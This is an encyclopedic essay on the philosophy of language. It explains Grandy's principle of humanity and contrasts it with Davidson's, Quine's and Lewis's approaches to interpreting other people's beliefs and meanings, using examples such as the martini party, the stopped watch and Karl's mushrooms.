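# The principle of humanity: interpreting people by the errors we would expect of them

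## Why does interpreting someone require an assumption about their errors?

The principle of humanity is a rule for working out what another person believes, wants and means. An interpreter who follows it ascribes the attitudes, including mistaken ones, that one would expect of someone in that person's situation. The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed it in 1973 as an alternative to the older and better-known principle of charity, on which an interpretation should make the person's beliefs mostly true, or the person mostly rational, by the interpreter's own standards. Both rules belong to a debate in the philosophy of language and mind about how to infer what people think from what they say and do, a difficulty that also arises in ordinary conversation.

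Suppose two friends are watching boats. A ketch sails past and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both kinds of boat have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. The speaker may have misjudged the position of that mast and formed a false belief. Or he may have seen it clearly and use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) gives these two readings in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* and thinks the second is more likely if the speaker has good eyes and a clear view. The speaker might also know the boat and the word, and have an odd wish to see whether his friend will correct him.

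If the listener knew that he took the boat for a ketch and was speaking sincerely, she could infer that he uses "yawl" to mean ketch. If she knew that he used the word as sailors do, she could infer that he had misidentified the boat. But she knows only that he seems to accept the sentence. Davidson calls a speaker's acceptance of a sentence "the vector of two forces" because it results from both what the sentence means to him and what he believes, so she has one observation and two unknowns. A listener can't work out what a speaker's words mean without knowing a good deal about his beliefs, but she has to understand his words to tell fine differences of belief apart.

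Desire adds a third unknown. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, a person flips a switch because she wants the light on and believes the switch turns it on. Someone who wanted to ring a bell and believed the switch rang it would move her finger in the same way. Davidson argues in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* that a choice generally depends on both how much a person values the possible consequences and how strongly she believes they will follow.

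The same action can fit different combinations of belief and desire. Suppose carrying an umbrella causes a walker 1 unit of annoyance, and she carries one only if p × s is greater than 1, where p is the probability she gives to rain and s is how much she minds getting soaked. She leaves it at home. She may hate getting wet (s = 10) and think rain very unlikely (p = 0.05), which gives 0.5, or she may hardly mind (s = 2) and think rain fairly likely (p = 0.4), which gives 0.8. If it then pours, she has badly misjudged the weather in the first case, but in the second she has taken a risk she knew about and hardly minded. Asking her helps only an interpreter who already understands her words.

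Everyday listeners escape the circle because they share most of a language and know a fair amount about each other. In the remark about the yawl, only one word is odd and the rest are familiar. To find out what listeners rely on, philosophers imagine a case without this shared background. Radical interpretation is the task of working out a subject's beliefs, desires and meanings without knowing any of them beforehand. The setting comes from Davidson's teacher, Willard Van Orman Quine, who imagined a linguist among speakers of a wholly unfamiliar language, with no dictionary and no bilingual helper. A rabbit runs by and somebody says "Gavagai!" Quine's linguist wanted a manual for translating such sentences into her own language. Davidson wanted an account of what the sentences mean, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can translate a sentence from one language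 into another without understanding either.

In *Knowledge and Content*, Siantonas (2023) sets out Davidson's procedure with a German speaker called Kurt. The interpreter starts from the sentences that Kurt holds true. She has to guess which these are, so she provisionally treats his utterances as sincere assertions and reconsiders if, say, his hearers laugh. She notices that he accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining around him and rejects it when it is dry. From many such cases she generalises that Kurt holds the sentence true if and only if it is raining. She then concludes that the sentence *is* true, in Kurt's language, if and only if it is raining.

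That last step does not follow from the one before it, because a generalisation about what Kurt accepts does not settle what his words mean. If he meant by "Es regnet" that the sun was shining, and was wrong about the weather every day, he would leave the same record. He would also leave it if he meant that it was snowing and always mistook rain for snow. If the interpreter puts no limit on error, she can give any sentence any meaning by ascribing suitable false beliefs to the speaker. She therefore has to assume something about how often people go wrong, or about the ways in which they do.

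The principle of charity supplies such an assumption by taking the speaker to be mostly right. It breaks the circle, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas put it in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by holding belief constant and then solving for meaning. The first solution is provisional. On a dry day, some people standing well back from a window with condensation running down it may say "Es regnet", and Kurt, right beside the glass, may contradict them. The interpreter can then keep her reading of the sentence and conclude that the others are mistaken. She keeps adjusting the meanings and beliefs she attributes in light of each other until neither needs further change.

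### Wilson, Quine and Davidson

The principle of charity began as a much narrower rule about what proper names refer to. In 1959 the philosopher Neil Wilson imagined a man called Charles who makes five assertions about "Caesar": that he conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar) and was married to Boudica, the British queen. Suppose that an interpreter understands all of Charles's other words and can examine every individual in the universe. Four of the assertions are true of Julius Caesar, and one is true of Boudica's husband. Wilson's rule is to pick the individual who makes the most assertions true. So "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar, and Charles is wrong about whom Caesar married.

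Wilson had a metaphysical purpose. Siantonas explains that he wanted to do away with "bare particulars", individuals considered apart from all their properties. It suited him for a name to get its reference from the descriptions associated with it. He had no interest in interpreting a whole language. The example works only because every word except "Caesar" already has a settled meaning, which confines the possible errors to five sentences.

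Quine cited Wilson in a footnote to *Word and Object* the following year and put the idea to a different use. His linguist needs to recognise the logical words in an unfamiliar language. Under Quine's tests, a particle means "not" if adding it to a sentence people accept produces one they reject, and vice versa. A connective means "and" if people accept the compound when, and only when, they accept both of its parts. A linguist who applies these tests will never report that a tribe accepts plain contradictions, because the words that seemed to produce the contradiction would have failed one of the tests.

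Quine's reason was that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation." Siantonas likens this to David Hume's argument about miracles, in which one should believe the less improbable of two improbable things. Here, it is less improbable that a linguist doing a very hard job made a slip than that a whole people is hopeless at logic. People apply the same maxim in their own language. When someone answers "yes and no", nobody takes the speaker to be affirming and denying the same thing. A translator who follows the maxim is wary of attributing startling errors, but she need not find as much truth as she can, and she may still attribute ordinary foolishness.

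Davidson used charity for a larger task than either of them had. In work from 1973 he was looking for evidence that could support a theory of an entire language, which would state the conditions under which each of its infinitely many sentences is true. His policy was to "maximize agreement", which meant interpreting Kurt and his fellow speakers as being right as often as possible. The interpreter has to judge what is right by her own opinions, since she has no other standard.

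He defended the policy on grounds beyond convenience, arguing that an error is only intelligible against a background of true belief. Siantonas gives the example of someone who says there is milk in the fridge when there is none. A listener can attribute that mistake to her only by assuming she is right about a great deal else: that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold, and that milk keeps better in the cold. Without those beliefs, there is little reason to think she was talking about milk or a fridge at all.

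Davidson's early work already let the interpreter expect some mistakes more than others. Siantonas notes that Davidson moves from maximising agreement to optimising it within the same 1973 paper, and in 1974 Davidson qualifies the policy further. He says the interpreter should count speakers right as far as possible, subject to considerations of simplicity, hunches about social conditioning, and her knowledge of "explicable error", by which he means false beliefs that common sense or science can explain. But he treated agreement as the default and explicable error as the exception, whereas Grandy's principle of humanity builds the expected errors into the rule.

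### Truth or rationality

The principle of charity can have two aims, which its defenders have not always distinguished. An interpreter can try to read a speaker as having as many true beliefs as possible, or as being rational, which means being consistent, responsive to evidence and sensible in choosing means to ends. These aims can favor different interpretations, because someone can reason well from poor evidence and reach a false belief, or arrive at a true one by a lucky guess.

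Wilson's rule concerns only truth. Siantonas observes that, for all Wilson tells us, Charles might have learned sentences about Caesar by rote, half of them false, and happened to forget most of the false ones. His "Caesar" would still refer to Julius Caesar. Quine's talk of silliness is closer to the other target, since many false beliefs are not silly.

Interpreters get a much more believable result about flat-earthers if they aim to find people rational rather than right. Davidson once suggested that perhaps nobody ever really believed that the earth is flat, since someone that wrong about the earth may not have been thinking about the earth at all. A strong preference for attributing true beliefs leads to this conclusion. An interpreter who cares about rationality would ask what evidence people had, and until travellers compared the stars visible from distant places, it was not absurd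 to believe that the earth was flat. Siantonas adds that Aristotle argued against flat-earthers by name, and it would be uncharitable to Aristotle to suppose that he had no opponents.

Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, nevertheless defends truth as the standard for interpreting people. He considers someone who regularly calls the water that drips on him from air conditioners "rain". Simply counting true beliefs seems to favour a meaning of "rain" that covers the drips, which is plainly wrong. Jackman replies that beliefs should not all count equally. One belief outweighs another if the speaker would keep the first and drop the second on learning that they cannot both be true. A man who finds out about the air conditioner will presumably give up "it is raining" sooner than his general beliefs about what rain is, so under the weighted rule he has made an ordinary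 mistake.

Jackman also points out that the two targets serve different purposes. Considerations of rationality help settle which attitudes a person has, such as what a hiker will believe and want on suddenly meeting a bear. A truth rule like Wilson's starts from the sentences the hiker accepts and settles what "bear" means in them. Davidson used charity for both purposes, often together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides his principle in two. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons in accordance with the laws of logic ("coherence") and that he believes what she would believe in his position, above all about things in plain view ("correspondence").

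### A method or a condition

The principle of charity is also ambiguous between a sound method for finding out what someone thinks and a claim about part of what it *is* to have beliefs, or for words to have meanings, whether or not there is an interpreter.

If charity is only a method for interpreting people, it can fail occasionally without much harm. A speaker might turn out to be wrong about nearly everything, and the interpreter would just have been unlucky. But if charity is part of what fixes meaning, there is no separate fact about meaning for an interpreter using it to get wrong, and a case where it gives the wrong answer is, as Jackman says, a counterexample rather than a mere exception. Jackman takes Wilson's rule to be of the second kind, because it was part of an answer to how words attach to things, and reads Quine's maxim of 1960 as common-sense guidance for translators.

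Much of the hostility to the principle of charity comes from treating it as a description of how people ordinarily interpret each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman found it implausible as such a description, because people easily ascribe false and even inconsistent beliefs to their neighbours, often correctly. Jackman replies that charity is a rule about what fixes the meanings of words and does not describe how people interpret each other.

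Davidson takes the strongest position. He wrote in 1974 that charity "is not an option" and that anyone who wants to understand others must count them right in most matters. An interpreter may withdraw any particular belief she has ascribed, but she cannot give up the principle and continue interpreting. Davidson said the same of rationality, arguing that if no reading of a creature's behaviour reveals beliefs that are largely consistent, and largely true by our standards, we have no reason to think it has beliefs at all. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assumption that a speaker reasons logically is not an empirical hypothesis about his intellectual capacities.

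Many readers object that charity, in its strongest role, makes people rational by definition. If nothing counts as having beliefs unless it is largely rational, then no experiment could show people to be systematically irrational. Yet whether people reason well looks like a question for psychologists to settle by giving people problems and seeing what they do. A psychologist who reports that people reason badly in some systematic way must already have interpreted her subjects, deciding what they believed and how they understood her questions, so a defender of charity can always reply that she misread them.

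## What does the principle of humanity say, and how far does it differ from charity?

Grandy's article, *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), starts from Quine's version of charity. According to Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, Grandy read Quine as asking translators to agree with speakers as far as possible about obvious truths. Grandy thought this was correct but not general enough. Obviousness comes in degrees, and it depends on where someone is looking, what he expects, what instruments he has and his past experience. A birdwatcher with binoculars may find it obvious that a speck over a field is a kestrel, while the friend beside her sees only a speck. So the more obvious something is to the speaker in his situation, the more a translator should worry about disagreeing with him about it. Grandy suspected that Quine left these factors out because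 they are hard to define in terms of observable behaviour.

### From prediction to likeness

Grandy bases his more general rule on the view that people translate one another's words mainly to predict and explain one another's behavior. An interpreter who knows what someone's sentences mean can infer some of his beliefs and desires, and from these she can predict how he will act.

To get from beliefs and desires to an expectation, she needs a model of how people act on them. Mathematical decision theory is one candidate. It takes a person's probabilities and preferences and computes which action has the highest expected value, much as in the sum about the umbrella. Grandy allows that this might work if we had somehow collected all of a person's attitudes, but he says that "this is not what we do in practice". Nobody has such a list for a neighbour. What the interpreter does have is herself.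 She imagines having the few beliefs and desires that seem relevant, considers what she would do, and expects the other person to do the same. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose influence Gibson sees in the article, predicts behaviour by asking what it would be rational to do.)

The method works only if the other person's beliefs and desires are related to one another roughly as the interpreter's are. Siantonas illustrates this with two translations. On the first, a bridegroom wants to dance with his bride and believes he will look clumsy. An interpreter can put herself in his place, feel how much a wedding dance matters, and predict that he will dance. On the second, the man wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. The interpreter can't tell whether he wants Leeds to lose or thinks the remaining shots will go in more often, so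 she can't predict what he will do next. The translation is therefore useless for Grandy's purposes, even if it fits every sound the man has made.

Grandy's principle of humanity is that a translation should attribute to a person a "pattern of relations among beliefs, desires, and the world" that is "as similar to our own as possible".

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity assumes that other people form beliefs much as she does, though what they believe may be quite different. Suppose a man looks at a watch that stopped an hour ago and says that it is ten past three. The interpreter knows that it is ten past four, but she also knows that people normally believe what a watch shows, and that she would have done so too. So she attributes to him the false belief that it is ten past three, and expects him to be surprised when he finds that the four o'clock train has gone. If she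 cared only about interpreting his statement as true, she would have some reason to suspect that by "three" he means four.

Grandy argues from what is useful to an interpreter, which doesn't rule out that someone's beliefs and desires might really connect in an outlandish way. The method would then serve us badly, but it wouldn't follow that he had no beliefs or that the strange translation was wrong. Siantonas finds Grandy mostly concerned with how we should translate. Grandy says that how much this also tells us about what makes a translation *correct* depends on how one thinks evidence is connected with truth. He therefore officially leaves open whether the principle is a method or a condition, though he goes on to draw conclusions about reference that suggest he wanted more than a method.

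### The man with the martini

Grandy's best-known example is set at a party. Paul has just arrived and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only guest with a real martini is in the garden, where Paul has not been, and he happens to be a philosopher.

An interpreter who maximises truth should take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, who has a martini and is a philosopher, because that makes Paul's remark true. If Paul means the man in front of him, he is wrong about both the man's drink and profession.

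Almost nobody would choose the first reading. Paul has never seen or heard of the man in the garden, so nothing could have led him to a belief about that man's drink or job. Both mistakes about the visible man are easy to explain. Water in a martini glass looks like a martini, and something like an overheard phrase or a corduroy jacket might lead a newcomer to take somebody for a philosopher. Under Grandy's principle, the interpreter should prefer "an explicable falsehood" to "a mysterious truth".

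The second reading also predicts Paul's behaviour better. If he wants to talk philosophy, it leads us to expect that he will walk across the room, ask the man with the glass what he works on, and look puzzled by the reply. The garden reading leads us to expect that he will go outside, and that he won't be surprised to learn that the man in front of him sells insurance. Paul's behaviour depends on whom he has in mind, though that doesn't settle whether his sentence is literally true, since the words "the man with a martini" fit only the man in the garden.

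Gibson's retelling of the case shows what caused the error. Paul overhears someone refer to the man beside him as Ron, a philatelist. He mishears both words and announces that John is a philosopher. A philosopher called John happens to be in the garden, but that has nothing to do with why Paul said the sentence. Two ordinary mishearings explain his false belief about Ron.

Grandy generalises from this case to what he calls a causal theory of belief, on which people form beliefs about physical objects with which they have had some causal contact, however indirect. Gibson notes that this closely follows Alvin Goldman's causal theory of knowledge, but applies the restriction to belief in general. Siantonas adds that Grandy uses his theory of belief to support a causal theory of reference, on which a speaker's words refer to things the speaker has some causal link to.

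A defender of truth-maximising charity can reply that interpreters don't judge one sentence at a time. Paul has many other beliefs about the man he is discussing, such as that the man is standing by the door, is bald and has a grey jacket. These are all true of the man in view and probably false of the man in the garden. If we count them too, taking Paul to mean the man in view may make more of his beliefs true.

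The reply fails if the philosopher in the garden is the other man's twin, also bald, wearing an identical jacket and standing by another door. Paul's beliefs about the man's looks are then true of both brothers. His belief that the man is within view is true only of the brother indoors, but his beliefs about the martini and the profession are true only of the one in the garden, so counting true beliefs again picks the brother in the garden. Yet Paul is still talking about the man he is looking at. Counting gave the right answer in the earlier version only because most of what Paul could see happened to distinguish the two men. An interpreter who asks how Paul came by his beliefs doesn't need to count them.

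### Was Davidson a target?

Few philosophers have held such a crude version of charity. Siantonas thinks Grandy was wrong to attribute it to Quine, whose maxim only warned translators against ascribing startling errors. Gibson also rejects the maximising reading of Quine. In *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language*, Fitzgerald (2008) accepts Grandy's criticisms of the Quinean principle Grandy had in mind, but argues that they do not apply to Davidson's refined principle.

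Davidson's own statements mostly support Fitzgerald. In his 1973 paper, Davidson moved from maximising agreement to optimising it, and he already told interpreters to "accept intelligible error". Grandy's article appeared the same year. Gibson thinks it may have influenced Davidson's revisions, but the dates don't show whether it did.

Over the next two years Davidson became more specific. He said that an interpreter may let speakers differ from her more over some sentences than others, and may consider anything about an individual that could have caused an anomaly. She should tolerate disagreement about theory more readily than about what is evident, and about how things are more readily than about how they look. It is understandable for someone to say mistakenly that the stick in the pond is bent, but much harder to believe that it looks straight to him. This is close to Grandy's point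 that the more obvious something is, the more agreement about it matters.

By 1975 Davidson held that whatever we know about how evidence supports belief can help us decide where to allow for error. In this respect, he wrote, the method of interpretation is "nothing but epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning". In 1984, in the introduction to his collected essays on language, he endorsed David Lewis's view that charity should aim to make a speaker as intelligible as possible, rather than to achieve sameness of belief. Gibson concludes that under the mature principle interpreters should minimise unwarranted beliefs, rather than false ones, as under the early principle. Correspondence also becomes harder to distinguish from coherence, because both now concern how well someone's beliefs fit with each other and with his circumstances.

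Davidson's later wording of the correspondence principle is even closer to Grandy's view. In the version quoted in Lander University's notes on charity, the interpreter looks for the feature of the world that she herself would be responding to in similar circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for the most basic beliefs, Davidson takes the object of a belief to be whatever in the world causes it. This gives the right answer in Grandy's party example, because the man with the glass of water caused Paul's remark and the man in the garden did not. Gibson quotes a book on Davidson by Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who also find Davidson's use of charity much more like humanity than his critics had supposed.

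Gibson still finds one substantive difference, over what can excuse an error. Davidson appeals to epistemic norms about what a person in that position would be justified in believing. Grandy appeals to how people's attitudes actually relate to each other and to the world. The two standards agree about the stopped watch and the martini glass, because anyone would be justified in trusting a watch or in taking the contents of a martini glass for a martini.

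The two principles can lead to different interpretations of a superstition. A sailor might refuse to leave harbour on a Friday and say that Fridays are unlucky. He has been through two storms that began on a Friday, and his shipmates talk that way. This evidence doesn't justify the belief, so an interpreter following Davidson has some reason to look for another reading, perhaps that he is expressing loyalty to a custom. An interpreter following Grandy can ascribe the belief if she recognises in herself the habit of making too much of a couple of coincidences. She may still end up with the other reading, but she doesn't start with a reason to prefer it.

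It isn't certain that Grandy intended this. He says that epistemological principles play a large role in deciding what we can reasonably ascribe to a speaker, and the one principle he offers, the causal theory of belief, itself looks like a norm. The philosopher Edward Stein reads him as also allowing principles of reasoning that depart from the norms, and Gibson follows Stein, noting that nothing in Grandy's article rules this out. On that reading, the more human mistakes are intelligible without being justified, the more humanity differs from mature charity. If poor evidence explained nearly all mistakes, the two rules would hardly ever disagree in practice.

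### Whether anyone believed that the earth was flat

Davidson's doubt about whether ancient people believed that the earth was flat fits badly with all this. He raised it in *Thought and Talk* (1975), within a page or two of the remark about epistemology. He doubted it because the ancients did not think of the earth as one of several large, cool, solid bodies circling a very hot star.

Under his own revisions, there is no reason to doubt that the ancients believed the earth was flat, since their evidence made the mistake reasonable. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity reaches the same verdict by imagining herself on the plain with no other evidence. She would have thought the earth was flat, so she ascribes that belief to them.

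Davidson's doubt comes from his claim that a belief can be about something only if the believer is right about that thing in most respects. He illustrates this threshold with the ancients, and one of his arguments for charity rests on it. Gibson separates the threshold from Davidson's advice about which of several interpretations to prefer, and the revisions to charity apply to that advice.

Gibson thinks the illustration gives the claim very little support. We may be unsure whether the ancients had beliefs about our earth even if there is a definite answer, just as a jar holds a definite number of coins whether or not anyone has counted them. Davidson needs the stronger conclusion that people with so many false beliefs would have no definite belief about the earth. Much later work on reference makes that conclusion doubtful. On causal theories such as Saul Kripke's, a name can refer to something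 through a chain of use that leads back to it, even if the speaker is wrong about most of that thing's properties.

The ancients might pass Davidson's threshold anyway. They knew that the earth was under their feet, that it held up their houses, that crops grew in it and that rain soaked into it. Davidson's example lists only astronomical beliefs, and it isn't obvious why those should count for more. So one can accept that a belief needs some true beliefs around it, as with the milk in the fridge, and still think that there were flat-earthers. Fitzgerald's defence is convincing about how Davidson's interpreter chooses between readings, but in the flat-earth passage Davidson still relies on truth when he asks what a belief is about.

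### How can an interpreter know someone's position?

Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter considers what she would think in the speaker's position, but that position seems to include what he already believes and wants. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock objects that she would have to know some of his attitudes before she could apply the principle, when the aim of radical interpretation is to discover those attitudes.

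Gibson thinks the objection takes the idea of stepping into someone's shoes too literally. Grandy's condition concerns the whole pattern of attitudes that an interpretation ascribes. An interpreter can draft two complete interpretations of the sailor, note what he has seen and done, and ask which draft connects his attitudes with those facts in a more familiar way. She doesn't need to know any of his beliefs in advance. She imagines herself in his position afterwards, when she uses the interpretation she has chosen to predict what he will do.

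A second worry is that she must already know what she believes and wants before she can compare his pattern with her own. Early charity has the same problem, since she cannot maximise agreement without knowing her own beliefs. Davidson held that having beliefs depends on how someone would interpret you. If so, the interpreter's beliefs depend on how another interpreter would interpret her, and so on without end. Gibson notes that Davidson's later charity avoids this regress, because it measures the speaker's beliefs against standards of evidence rather than the interpreter's own beliefs.

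Could humanity avoid the regress in a similar way? Grandy relies on our ability to imagine ourselves in other people's situations, but an interpreter who does this is again reporting on her own mind. She might instead use a psychological theory of how human attitudes typically connect, but researchers could confirm such a theory only by ascribing attitudes to many people, so it can't explain how ascription gets started. The remaining option Gibson considers is that some connections between attitudes are part of the concepts of belief and desire, including some that are not norms of good reasoning. He thinks this could work in principle, though he finds little sign that Davidson held such a view.

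These problems matter most to someone who wants to explain what it is to have beliefs. Gibson points out that Grandy was explaining translation and could assume that people know a good deal about minds. An ordinary interpreter can assume this too.

### An error that nearly everyone makes

In the cases so far, the interpreter knows better than the speaker, having seen the church clock or knowing what is in the glass. A mistake that almost everybody makes is a harder test, because the interpreter may make it too.

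In a hypothetical village without telescopes, people apply one word to pebbles, sparks and stars, but not to oxen or hills. The natural translation is "small", which makes the villagers badly wrong about stars. A visitor who knows as little astronomy as they do will translate the word that way without noticing any error. A visiting astronomer could instead take the word to mean "small" for things on the ground and "small-looking" for things in the sky, which would make everything the villagers say true.

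If the astronomer only wants to maximise truth, she should choose the two-part meaning. Davidson would give her reasons to resist it, since he tells interpreters to consider simplicity and to insist less on agreement about things people can't observe well. But she would still start by presuming that the villagers are right about the stars and then find grounds for an exception. Under the principle of humanity, both visitors should ascribe the belief that the stars are small, whether or not they share the mistake, because people who have only their eyes to go on tend to think so.

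The villagers are wrong about one subject, but philosophers also discuss the extreme case in which interpreter and speaker are both wrong about nearly everything around them. Thorpe (2017), in *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error*, imagines two brains in vats, wired together so that they have the same hallucination. Each thinks that it has hands and that the sun is shining. If one interprets the other, it will find that they agree about almost everything, and almost all of these shared beliefs will be false.

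The case was an objection to Davidson, who had argued from charity that nobody could be massively mistaken about the world. Critics such as Barry Stroud replied that charity guarantees only that speaker and interpreter agree. Thorpe answers that Davidson's rule requires more than agreement. He distinguishes two views that people had confused. On "agreement interpretivism", an interpretation is correct if it gives the speaker beliefs that mostly match the interpreter's. On "truth interpretivism", the beliefs must mostly be true. Thorpe attributes the second view to Davidson. He thinks Davidson often mentions the interpreter's "own standards" because someone aiming at the truth has to rely on what she takes to be true.

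Thorpe gets this reading from what Davidson says an interpretation has to explain. Suppose the presence of a cat typically causes a Portuguese speaker to say "lá se vai um gato". The interpreter wants to explain why he says it in those circumstances, so she has to be right about the circumstances. If she is hallucinating, she may have an excellent explanation of how he behaves in an imagined world, but she hasn't explained what he is doing in the real one. A brain in a vat therefore can't carry out radical interpretation correctly, however well it gets on with its companion.

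Thorpe also argues that the agreement view contradicts itself. Suppose two interpreters, one who knows everything and one whose beliefs are all false, each interpret a woman who has hands by assuming that she agrees with them. The first concludes that she believes she has hands. The second thinks she has no hands, so he concludes that she doesn't believe she has any. If following the rule of agreement makes an interpretation correct, she both has the belief and lacks it.

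Humanity could face a version of this problem. Grandy tells us to interpret a speaker so that her pattern of attitudes is as much like *our own* as possible, and creatures with a different psychology would presumably find a different pattern in the same person. One set of interpreters has got her wrong if humanity is only a method for finding out what she believes, but if it is supposed to determine what she believes, its defender has to say which interpreters' pattern does so.

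The rules give different results for a single brain in a vat. Suppose it produces the sentence "There is a round red thing before me" whenever an electrode sends a certain voltage into the visual part of the brain. Colin McGinn, whose discussion Siantonas sets out, argues that Davidson's method would make the sentence mean that the electrode is sending that voltage. The brain would then be right nearly every time it spoke. A brain in the next vat that had the same hallucination and interpreted the first by agreement alone would take the sentence to be about a round red thing and count it as true.

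McGinn finds the electrode reading incredible. He proposes to work out the brain's experiences from its perceptual system and then assume that it trusts those experiences, as people generally do. On his reading, the brain wrongly believes that there is a round red thing in front of it. The principle of humanity seems to recommend very much the same reading, since anyone who had those experiences and no hint that they were in a vat would believe the same.

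Thorpe would object that an interpreter can observe a cat but not how things seem to somebody else, which she could hardly find out without first interpreting what he says. McGinn appeals to the perceptual system to meet that kind of difficulty, but he assumes that we can tell what someone experiences from how their brain works. Grandy's causal theory of belief complicates the answer further, because a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has had no contact with any particular ball or cat. On that theory it has no beliefs about one, though it might still hold the general belief that *something* round and red is there.

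## Can the principle be stated precisely?

Grandy asks interpreters to find a pattern of attitudes as similar as possible to their own, but he doesn't say how to measure similarity. A man who trusts a stopped watch shares the interpreter's habit of believing what watches show, but he has the wrong time and she doesn't. Grandy's principle gives the right result only if the shared habit counts for more than the difference about the time. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed a more exact condition the following year.

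Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines a man called Karl. His interpreters know everything about him as a physical system: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his particles are doing, and what would happen to him in other circumstances. They know nothing else about him in particular, and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis uses this imaginary task to ask how the physical facts about Karl settle what Karl thinks. He is therefore looking for a condition, whereas Grandy left open whether his principle was a method or a condition.

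Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis would first work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his evidence and behaviour, treating speech as just more behaviour, and only then ask what Karl's sentences mean. Two of Lewis's six constraints apply to the first step. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his action has the highest expected value of those open to him. Under Lewis's version of the principle of charity, we should represent Karl as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire".

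### The same method, different evidence

Like Davidson, Lewis accepts that we have to judge what Karl ought to believe by our own standards. But Karl has lived a different life, so he may have had no reason to believe some of the things we believe, and his evidence or training may have led him into understandable mistakes. A crude version of charity would overlook these differences and attribute our beliefs and desires to him, as far as the other constraints allow.

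Lewis's improved version compares how Karl and his interpreters arrive at their beliefs. There must be some inductive method, meaning a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. There must also be some system of basic values, covering what people want for its own sake, that would yield roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his. If M is the method and V the system of values, the condition is:

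M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

V(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

Suppose Karl finds a brown mushroom in a wood and eats it. He and we both estimate the chance that the next mushroom of a kind is harmless as (harmless cases + 1)/(all cases + 2), where the added numbers prevent a short run of luck from producing certainty. Karl has come across three of these mushrooms, all harmless, so he puts the chance that this one is safe at 4/5, or 0.8. We have come across a hundred, of which only ten were harmless, so we put it at 11/102, or about 0.11. Karl and we both value a safe meal at +1, poisoning at −3 and leaving the mushroom alone at 0.

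For Karl, eating is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so he has a good reason to eat. He is badly wrong about the mushroom, but we would have made the same mistake if we had seen only what he has seen.

If we attribute our own belief to Karl, eating is worth about −2.6 by the shared values, and his behaviour makes no sense. We could instead keep that belief and change what he wants. If poisoning is x times as bad for him as a safe meal is good, eating is worth 11/102 − (91/102)x, which is at least zero only if x is no more than 11/91, or about 0.12. We would have to say that Karl minds being poisoned at most about an eighth as much as he enjoys a safe plate of mushrooms.

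We could instead keep the shared values and raise Karl's confidence to at least 0.75, the level at which eating becomes worthwhile. But crude charity gives us no reason to change the belief rather than the desire, since either change makes him less like us. The improved version favors changing the belief, because his three harmless mushrooms explain his confidence and nothing in his history explains indifference to poison.

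These interpretations also lead us to expect different behavior. If Karl is misinformed, we would expect him to stop eating the mushrooms once we show him our records. If he already shares our belief and hardly minds being poisoned, he would learn nothing new from the records, and we would expect him to keep eating the mushrooms.

Lewis insists on the word "approximately" because training can affect a person's method and values as well as his evidence. Karl, for example, may or may not have learned to be wary of hasty generalisation, or to like raw eel. If we knew from common sense exactly what training does to people, Lewis would build that into the principle. Otherwise he would leave it out and apply the principle less strictly.

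The condition also depends heavily on what counts as a method. One instruction might be to use the mushroom rule after seeing a hundred mushrooms, but to conclude that the moon is hollow after seeing three. It leads from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to the belief that the moon is hollow. If any such pairing counted as an inductive method, we could ascribe almost any belief to someone whose evidence differed from ours. Lewis obviously didn't intend this, but his 1974 wording doesn't exclude it. In later work, he says more about which methods are reasonable.

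### Fit and humanity

In *New Work* (1983), Lewis divides the constraints differently. He begins with principles of fit, which tie the content of a mental state to its usual causes and effects. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. A state typically caused by round things before the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. Beliefs and desires need a more elaborate treatment, and Lewis offers a simplified mathematical model, given here in the notation of Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023).

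An interpretation consists of two functions over possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way that everything might be. The probability function P gives the likelihood of each world by the person's lights before the evidence comes in, and so determines what he will believe after any particular evidence. The utility function U states how good each world is by his basic values. If he has received evidence e, the value to him of doing b is a weighted average:

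value of b after e = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w | e and b) × U(w)

Here P(w | e and b) is the probability of w given that he has received e and does b. The pair P and U fits him if, whatever evidence he received, he would do something that the pair ranks at least as high as any alternative.

We can put the mushroom rule in this form. It describes someone who starts by thinking that every proportion of harmless mushrooms, from none to all, is equally likely, and updates on each mushroom he comes across. His P therefore determines both how confident he is after three harmless mushrooms and how confident he would be after reading our records. To check the fit, we need to know what he would do in both cases, even if he never sees the records.

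Many strange interpretations pass even this demanding test. Suppose two worlds are identical in everything Karl ever observes and does, but the things he never observes carry on as usual in one and are uniformly horrible in the other. A sensible interpretation might give the ordinary world a probability of 0.09 and a utility of +2, and the horrible world a probability of 0.01 and a utility of −8. Together they have a probability of 0.10 and contribute 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10 to the weighted sum.

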